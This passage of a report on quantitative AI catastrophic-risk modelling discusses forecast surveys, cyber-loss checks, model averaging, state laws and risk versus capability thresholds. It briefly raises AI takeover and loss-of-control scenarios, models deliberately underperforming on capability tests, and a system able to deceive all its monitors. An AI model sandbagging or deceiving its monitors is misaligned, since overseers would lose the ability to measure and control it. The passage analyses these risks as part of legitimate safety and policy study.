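Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents, who now knew the trial's results, again estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, none of them virologists, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The best predictors of the trial thus gave a somewhat lower median estimate of epidemic risk, but the group is too small to show that the lower estimate is more accurate.

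Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of epidemic risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%. These forecasts roughly fit a fixed risk of about 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. Respondents may have attributed much of the present risk to laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, which a beginner's success rate would not affect.

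The answers can also be checked for consistency. In the first survey, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.3%. For a future trial with 25% success, the panel's median risk estimate was 0.7%. Individual respondents need not have been inconsistent, because these are medians for different questions and the second concerned newer AI models. But a modeller who used 0.7% as the risk implied by a 25% success rate would have to explain why the median estimate was lower in the first survey, when respondents expected roughly that rate.

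The trial tested the panel's judgment about one input, how successful beginners would be in the laboratory. It provided no evidence on how many people would attempt an attack or whether an outbreak would spread, and those inputs account for much of the uncertainty in models of biological attacks.

### Checks against past cyber losses

Cyberattacks happen often enough that some estimates can be checked against real outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistently measured yearly losses do not rise, something in the model is probably wrong.

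Smaller effects are much harder to detect. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small firms implies 128 successful attacks a year. If 3% of them become public, that is about four a year. A tenfold increase would raise the public count to about 38, which would be obvious. A doubling would raise it to about eight on average, but about one year in eight would still have four or fewer by chance. A change in disclosure rules could also hide the effect or create a false one.

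Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that AI caused it. AI abilities and the number of attacks both keep changing, so it is hard to link a rise to a particular level of AI ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests recording the best downloadable model and the best closed model at each date, since attackers can use them in different ways. It also identifies a prediction that security companies could check. In one of SaferAI's models, each ransomware group carries out many more double-extortion attacks, which steal and lock a victim's files, once AI can solve every task in BountyBench.

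A model that matches ordinary losses may still be wrong about extreme ones. Touzet and colleagues warn that some widely used cyber-risk calculations assume that extreme losses are very rare and that risk factors are independent, which can understate the largest losses. Past data may not reveal the error, because a 20-year record will usually contain no once-in-a-century loss.

Forecasts of experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control who gets which AI. SaferAI's team hopes to publish predictions for cyber uplift trials before the results, and expects this to be the least noisy test available. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend comparing trial data with a model's estimates before adding the data to the model. After a modeller has used a result to set an input, comparing the model's estimates with that result no longer tests the model.

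### Sensitivity and stable rankings

Sensitivity analysis varies an input and measures how much the estimate changes. If the estimate barely changes across an input's plausible range, an error within that range matters little. But if a small change in the input reverses the conclusion, nobody should rely on the conclusion until better evidence is available.

Murray and colleagues used a measure called Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of total risk before and after learning the true value of one factor:

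δ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | x) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of total risk y, f(y | x) is the distribution once factor x is known, and E is the average over the possible values of x. A score of 0 means that learning x would not change the distribution of y. If the total is equally likely to be high or low, and learning x would always shift those odds to 90:10 one way or the other, then δ is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. In the cyber models, the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so research on just one of them would leave most of that uncertainty unresolved.

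Modellers can also check whether a ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest doing this with Shapley values, which divide a change in risk among its causes. Rankings of safeguards can be checked in the same way. Suppose yearly damage is $100 million in one model, and patching would cut it by 40%, training by 25% and backups by 10%. In another model, the damage is $2 billion and the cuts are 30%, 20% and 5%. The damage estimates differ twentyfold, but in both models patching ranks first, training second and backups third.

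That helps a defender decide what to do first, but not how much to spend. If patching cost $100 million, it would save $40 million under the first model and $600 million under the second. The models' agreement on the order is also weak evidence, since two unrelated models would rank three options the same way one time in six. The order may even result from how analysts drew the diagram, as it may have in the bow-tie model of loss of control.

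### A reviewer and three false estimates

Expert review is supposed to catch errors that calculations miss. SaferAI tested its own review process by planting three false probabilities among twelve, and the one expert who took part disputed all three. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes the expert's comments.

| Attack step | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
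| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than an ordinary review because the team had warned the expert that some values might be false. Two of the objections were also mild. The published log covers only the three false values, so it doesn't show how many of the nine genuine values the expert disputed. Someone who disputed six of the twelve values at random would catch all three false ones about 9% of the time.

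The expert suggested correcting 85% to 60%, most of the way back to the original 50%. The expert may have believed 60%, or the false 85% may have influenced the answer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model can pull their estimates towards it. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

The false values also show why checking only the total is not enough. Together they would have multiplied the attack's chance of success by 1.70 × 1.29 × 0.28, or 0.61. Because the errors partly cancelled out, a reviewer who saw only the final figure would have found it 39% too low, although the estimate for collecting files was too low by a factor of 3.6. A defender using the model would have concluded that the files were already well protected.

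### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

Suppose a model estimates total risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per success. If its count of attackers is ten times too low both with and without AI, its estimate of total risk is also ten times too low. But every safeguard still reduces the total by the same percentage, AI still raises it by the same ratio, and each factor's Shapley share is unchanged, so all the rankings stay the same. No comparison within the model can reveal the error, because it affects both sides equally.

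A sensitivity analysis can't easily reveal a missing scenario, because it varies only the inputs the model contains, and only over ranges the modeller thought plausible. Comparing two methods helps if they rely on different evidence, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that both could be wrong.

### Several models and the weather analogy

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the findings of their workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts were beginning to agree that the field should use several models instead of looking for a single best one. Different decisions need different models. A model used to judge whether risk has crossed a limit has to show clearly what happens near that limit, while one used to choose between safeguards has to represent the causes each safeguard acts on.

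Jackson and colleagues also propose averaging the results of models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists, epidemiologists and weather forecasters do. They point to Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model a weight based on how well it has predicted. For K models:

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ | D)

P(y | Mₖ) is the probability of outcome y under model k, and P(Mₖ | D) is that model's weight, updated on the data D. The updated weight is proportional to the starting weight times the probability of the data under that model.

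Suppose one weather model gives an 80% chance of rain every day and another gives 40%, and they start with equal weights. If it rains on seven of the next ten days, that is enough evidence to raise the first model's weight from 50% to 83%, and the combined forecast for the next day is 73%.

Catastrophe models, by contrast, are hard to tell apart using a few years of evidence. Suppose one model implies a yearly chance of 1% and another implies 0.1%. If they start with equal weights and ten years pass without a catastrophe, the weights become 48% and 52%, and the combined estimate falls only from 0.55% to 0.53%. It would take about 250 such years to make the lower model ten times as credible as the higher one. Long before then, AI will have changed too much for either model to still apply.

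Without outcomes to learn from, modellers must use judgment to decide how much weight to give each model. They could base the weights on how accurately each model predicts related results, such as those of laboratory trials, but a model that is good at predicting trials may be bad at predicting how many people would attack. Giving every model equal weight is also a judgment, and it gives more influence to approaches that more teams have copied.

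Averaging models' estimates reduces error only if the models make different errors. Suppose each model's estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about three if the models' errors are independent, but by a factor of about eight if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding a thousand more models with the same correlation would hardly reduce that factor.

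Two estimates of biological risk roughly agree, but it is hard to tell whether they are independent. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, raising science graduates' laboratory success by ten percentage points, with nothing else changed, adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or 0.03 per point. This is close to the 0.02 implied by the estimates of people who forecast the Active Site trial. The two estimates cover different events, so some of the match may be luck. They may also share assumptions, because Righetti set several inputs using an earlier panel run by the same institute that surveyed the trial forecasters.

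Disagreement between estimates can be more useful if modellers change one thing at a time. Human and simulated experts gave widely different estimates for the same SaferAI ransomware model, so the gap had to come from their inputs rather than the model's structure. Averaging the two totals would have hidden the source of the disagreement.

### Recording assumptions and updating

Jackson and colleagues consider it more practical to track a model's assumptions than to validate the whole model. They recommend recording the evidence behind each input and how confident the modellers are in it, so that the people maintaining the model can see which inputs new information affects. For example, SaferAI's figure for the number of attempts per ransomware group was worth re-examining after Anthropic reported a criminal group working much faster.

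The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update estimates, but they generally preferred to do so when the evidence changed instead of relying only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or a failed assumption could each justify an update. For example, SecureBio and RAND found that wrong advice from AI had held back many participants in the Active Site trial. Newer models make fewer of those mistakes, which is a reason to update estimates that rely on that finding. Fixed dates are still useful as a backup, because an assumption can become outdated without any event that prompts someone to check it.

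Modellers can also decide in advance how far each possible result should move an estimate, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. The possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the next trial will find a large uplift, which would raise the estimate to 0.7%. The estimate after any other result must then average 0.2%, because 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after bad news but never lower it after good news should already have a higher estimate.

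Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts that researchers could test by repeating Active Site's trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the median respondent expected that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Updates also depend on information that AI companies may not want to publish. Workshop participants suggested that an independent body collect it. They cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to report problems directly to their regulator. They also wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge developers' models, and thought no organisation should audit a developer it also sells services to. Some doubted the field has enough resources to keep its models up to date as AI changes.

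## Comparing risks across domains and setting limits

A government choosing between better cyber defences and better preparation for epidemics has to compare estimates that different teams made for different purposes. The measures of harm and the gaps in evidence also differ between domains.

| Risk | Unit of harm | Usual form of estimate | Strongest evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
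| Cyberattack | Money lost per year | Range of expected losses for each scenario | Incident records; tests on simulated networks | Frequency and size of the largest attacks |
| Chemical | Deaths and injuries per attack | Usually part of a joint CBRN figure | A little over 300 recorded attacks | How far AI helps with production and delivery |
| Biological | Deaths per epidemic | Yearly chance of an epidemic above a set death toll | Laboratory trial with beginners; expert surveys | How many capable people would attack |
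| Radiological | Area contaminated and cost of closing it | Usually part of a joint CBRN figure | About a dozen recorded attacks | How easily an attacker could get a strong source |
| Nuclear | Deaths and destruction per weapon | Usually part of a joint CBRN figure | Decades without a known weapon outside government | How far AI could speed up state programmes |
| Loss of control | No agreed unit | Chance of a catastrophe by a given year | Safety tests; the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Whether capable systems would act against people, and whether anyone could stop them |

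Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes these risks by seven attributes, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a person or an AI causes it, and whether it follows a direct path. CBRN attacks and cyberattacks have almost the same profile. In both, somebody deliberately uses a capable model and the harm follows step by step, although an AI could also carry out a cyberattack with no person involved. Chin divides loss of control into a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual loss of control. A sudden takeover also follows a direct path, so a modeller can at least try to estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. A gradual loss of control is unintended and comes from many systems affecting each other, as when trading algorithms helped cause the 2010 stock market "flash crash". A chain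 of steps describes this poorly, so Chin recommends methods that look for dangerous interactions between parts that each work as designed.

The scheme is less useful for comparing weapons. Chin gives all four CBRN types one profile, which hides most of the differences in the table. Chin also lists their harm as falling mainly on those directly involved, which is hard to accept for an epidemic. The scheme contains no probabilities, so it can help a modeller choose a method but not rank the risks.

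### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

Several of the best-known estimates look as if they could go on one scale:

| Estimate | Figure | Period | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study of 24 AI risks | 21% | About five years | Cyberattacks or weapons causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or any of eight other harms |
| Bow-tie model | 12.8% | Until 2070 | Any loss of control, with no minimum harm |
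| Carlsmith's six premises | 5.1% | Until 2070 | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power |
| Righetti's lone attackers, with AI help | 1.1% | One year | Epidemic killing more than 10,000 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 0.3% | One year | Human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people |

The estimates cover different periods, which is enough to make their order misleading. Spread evenly over the 44 years to 2070, the bow-tie model's 12.8% is about 0.3% a year, less than a third of the figure for lone attackers. An even spread is doubtful, because most of the danger may come in the few years after developers build systems capable enough to escape control. If so, a modeller would have to forecast when those systems will arrive to turn the 12.8% into a yearly rate.

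Adjusting for severity is harder. To compare the panel's 0.3% with a forecast for epidemics that kill a million people, a modeller has to know how quickly the chance of an epidemic falls as its death toll rises. The 0.3% becomes 0.03% if the chance is inversely proportional to the death toll, but about 0.09% if it is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll. Cyber modellers can estimate this relationship from thousands of recorded losses, but there are no deliberate epidemics on that scale to use as data.

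A low figure may also reflect a narrow question. Righetti left out states, for example, while the Delphi category covers everything from criminal malware to nuclear weapons. The figures also don't all isolate AI's contribution. The panel's 0.3% includes epidemics that would happen without AI, whereas all of the 12.8% depends on AI. Righetti gives both the total risk and the increase due to AI, which is about 0.9 percentage points. A health ministry planning hospital capacity needs the total, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the increase.

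### From probabilities to deaths and dollars

Expected deaths per year put some of these figures on a common footing. The Forecasting Research Institute panel thought that the yearly chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The smallest increase in expected deaths consistent with that is:

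(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200 deaths a year

The true increase would be larger than 1,200 deaths a year because the forecast counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. With the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic in Righetti's model, it would be 30,000 a year. Calling 1,200 a minimum assumes that AI adds epidemics without making the others less deadly. The figure is derived from the forecast and doesn't measure AI's current effect, since a later panel still put the risk at 0.3% after AI had passed the test.

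To compare this with cyberattacks, an analyst can convert the deaths into dollars. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, 1,200 deaths come to $10.5 billion a year, about the same as the damage from one NotPetya attack every year.

That price comes from how people trade money against small risks to their own lives. If each of 10,000 people would pay $875 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average. Using it here assumes that the hundred-thousandth death in an epidemic matters as much as a single death in a road accident, and that a figure for Americans applies to victims everywhere. It leaves out illness, closed schools and lost trade, as well as what people would pay to prevent a disaster that could bring down the institutions they rely on.

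The equal totals describe very different futures. A country hit by an attack like NotPetya every year would have a steady, expensive problem that firms could budget for and insure against. The added epidemic risk would cause no deaths in almost 99 years out of 100, then at least 100,000 at once, valued at $875 billion or more. The method fails for human extinction. Eight billion lives at $8.75 million each come to $70,000 trillion, which is hundreds of times the world's annual economic output and more than anyone could pay to prevent anything. Even that sum omits everyone who would have been born later.

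Analysts can avoid some of the difficulty of comparing risks across domains by reporting casualties and financial losses separately. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples of both measures, expected casualties per year and expected losses in pounds per year. A modeller could report both, along with the chances of exceeding 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, and leave the decision-maker to judge how much worse the largest disasters are.

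### What the law requires

California and New York have each written a definition of catastrophe into law, while the European Union lists kinds of risk. None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus other large-scale risks the developer identifies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
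| Likelihood that triggers duties | No figure; developers set their own criteria | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Main duty | Model and estimate each risk, and proceed only if it is acceptable | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same as California, with faster incident reports |
| Status | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that began on 2 August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

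The EU code goes furthest on risk modelling. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to write scenarios for each risk, model how it could come about using at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be in words, such as "moderate", or a range of percentages and euros. For each of the four listed risks, developers must also define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail.

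A developer could therefore comply without calculating anything. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "state of the art" and that the field has not agreed on a definition. Signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law behind it, the AI Act. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties under the Act on 2 August 2026.

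California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers risks to which a developer's model would "materially contribute" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York first passed a different definition, with a cut-off of 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final version, which New York's governor signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's threshold of more than 50 people (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A state office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

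The wording of the final bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), affects which risk models are relevant. The harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of ordinary ransomware attacks would not count, whatever their combined cost. For CBRN weapons, expert-level help from a model is enough. For cyberattacks, the model must act with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs AI at every step may fall outside the definition. Most published cyber risk models, however, describe human attackers. The definition also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The bill excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which is a rough version of the no-AI baseline.

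These cut-offs are far below those in most forecasts. The panel's 0.3% is its estimate for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is 2,000 times the 50 deaths that would count as a catastrophe in the legal sense. The chance of a catastrophe in that sense must be higher than 0.3%, but we can't tell from the forecast how much higher.

Both state laws may also be short-lived. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

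### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other fields do set numerical limits on risk. For large aircraft, American and European rules require any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be extremely improbable, which the regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is based on past accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by faulty systems. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one in ten million flight hours among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. They also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

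Under one of the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. At an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 a year, that allows about 5 added deaths per 10 million people a year. The commission's staff also use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. These are goals for regulating the industry, and individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them.

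Aviation and nuclear power have natural units of exposure, the flight hour and the reactor-year, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If a government accepted a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and 20 advanced models were in use, each model's equal share would be 1 in 200,000 a year. But an attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so the risk from each model depends on the others. An unsafe model that anyone can download could use up the whole 1 in 10,000, and other developers could do nothing about it.

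Aviation's limit also relies on engineers being able to list the ways an aircraft can fail and look up how often its parts break. If AI regulators copied the figure of one in a billion without similar knowledge of AI systems, their rule would look strict, but nobody could check whether a system met it.

### How much risk modelling developers do

Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, contain few of the numbers a risk model needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown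 risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control tended to describe research directions instead of measures.

A developer that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so known methods could close much of the gap. The exception is risk analysis, where the best practices combined would score only 39%. The scores measure written promises rather than what companies do. SaferAI, which produced them, also builds risk models and may value such models more than others would. Readers can still check the central finding by looking for a numerical risk tolerance in each framework.

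The thresholds in the frameworks contain parts of scenarios. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Amazon's threshold describes a moderately skilled person whom AI enables to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that exploit them. OpenAI's "High" level includes AI that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which resembles a risk estimate but has no figure. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, instead of abilities alone. A modeller could build on any of these, but would have to add the number of attackers, their chance of success and the size of the damage.

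Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closer to a real risk model, but it gives its estimates in words. METR accepted the report's rating of "low" mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The EU code would allow estimates in words, but they would not show whether the risk was below any particular number.

### Why a partial model gives a lower bound

No published model covers every way that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. If a model's estimates for the scenarios it covers are sound, its total is a lower bound on the true risk. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound, and that nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. In cybersecurity, modellers can work from a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, but no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons or loss of control.

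A risk model that leaves out some routes to disaster can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10 in 10,000 a year, and a model covers three separate routes with an annual chance of 2 in 10,000 each. The total is 6 in 10,000, which is under the limit. If the modeller has missed two more routes with a chance of 3 in 10,000 each, the real total is 12 in 10,000 and the system exceeds the limit. If the three known routes had instead added up to 15 in 10,000, the system would exceed the limit regardless of any missing routes.

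Ranking defences requires a less complete list of routes to harm than setting a limit does. Suppose one safeguard would reduce the risk from known routes by 3 in 10,000 and another would reduce it by 1 in 10,000. The second is better overall only if it reduces the risk from missing routes by at least 2 in 10,000 more than the first does, which is a third of those routes' total risk. That could happen, particularly if the modeller chose the scenarios with the first safeguard in mind. But missing routes don't affect the ranking if both safeguards reduce their risk by the same amount, even though they still count towards the limit.

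To certify safety, a modeller needs an upper bound on risk, and the best way to get one is to find a step that every route must pass through. For nuclear weapons, that step is obtaining fissile material. A group's chance of building a weapon can't be higher than its chance of getting enough material, however many routes the modeller has missed. For a chemical attack, the number of people within reach limits the harm, though not the probability. Cyberattacks and loss of control have no known equivalent, except that an AI model too weak to help with any route adds almost no risk.

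### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, while a capability threshold specifies an ability at which a developer must act. The case for risk thresholds is that the same ability can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another. For example, a model that anyone can download may get the same test scores as one behind strong safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers who set no explicit limit on risk still set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders cannot examine an unwritten limit. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that people can tell when they are approaching a numerical threshold, which is much harder with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

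The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can test a model's abilities before release without guessing how many people would misuse it. Risk estimates are often too uncertain to show whether a model exceeds a limit. In Righetti's risk model, 90% of the simulated results with AI lay between about 1,200 and 305,000 expected deaths a year. A limit of 10,000 would fall well inside that range, so a company could pass or fail depending on which assumptions it chose. This is a serious weakness when the company does its own modelling. Capability tests have faults too, since a model may deliberately underperform, but an outside evaluator can repeat them.

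The two kinds of threshold work better together. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues is based on an approach in which a developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, then uses a risk model to turn that limit into a pair of measurable conditions. If a key risk indicator, such as a test score, passes a set level, a key control indicator, which measures how well safeguards work, must also pass a set level. The EU code similarly lets developers add risk estimates to its capability tiers. The Bayesian network proposed for cyber thresholds would also connect test results to a limit on risk.

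For example, suppose the limit is an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Under the risk model, an AI with a certain test score would add an estimated 1 in 2,000 a year without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 80% of that risk before release. Engineers can test whether they do without re-estimating the total risk each time a filter changes.

The 80% figure depends on the estimate of added risk. If that risk could be ten times higher, at 1 in 200, the safeguards would have to remove 98% of it. To be safe in either case, a developer would have to meet the 98% figure and add a margin for scenarios missing from the model. If better evidence showed that the true risk was at most twice the estimate, 90% would be enough. A developer that finds strong safeguards expensive therefore has a reason to pay for better risk research. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest using cautious,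 upper-end estimates to enforce thresholds, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

Some events may be so severe that no probability of them is tolerable. Touzet and colleagues would require guarantees against those events and use probabilities for the rest. Aviation rules similarly limit the probability of a catastrophe and also require that no single failure can cause one. For AI, a regulator could require several independent barriers against loss of control, however unlikely the developer believes it to be. The regulator could check that the barriers exist without relying on the developer's estimate, but would still need evidence that no single fault, such as a system that can deceive all its monitors, could defeat them all.
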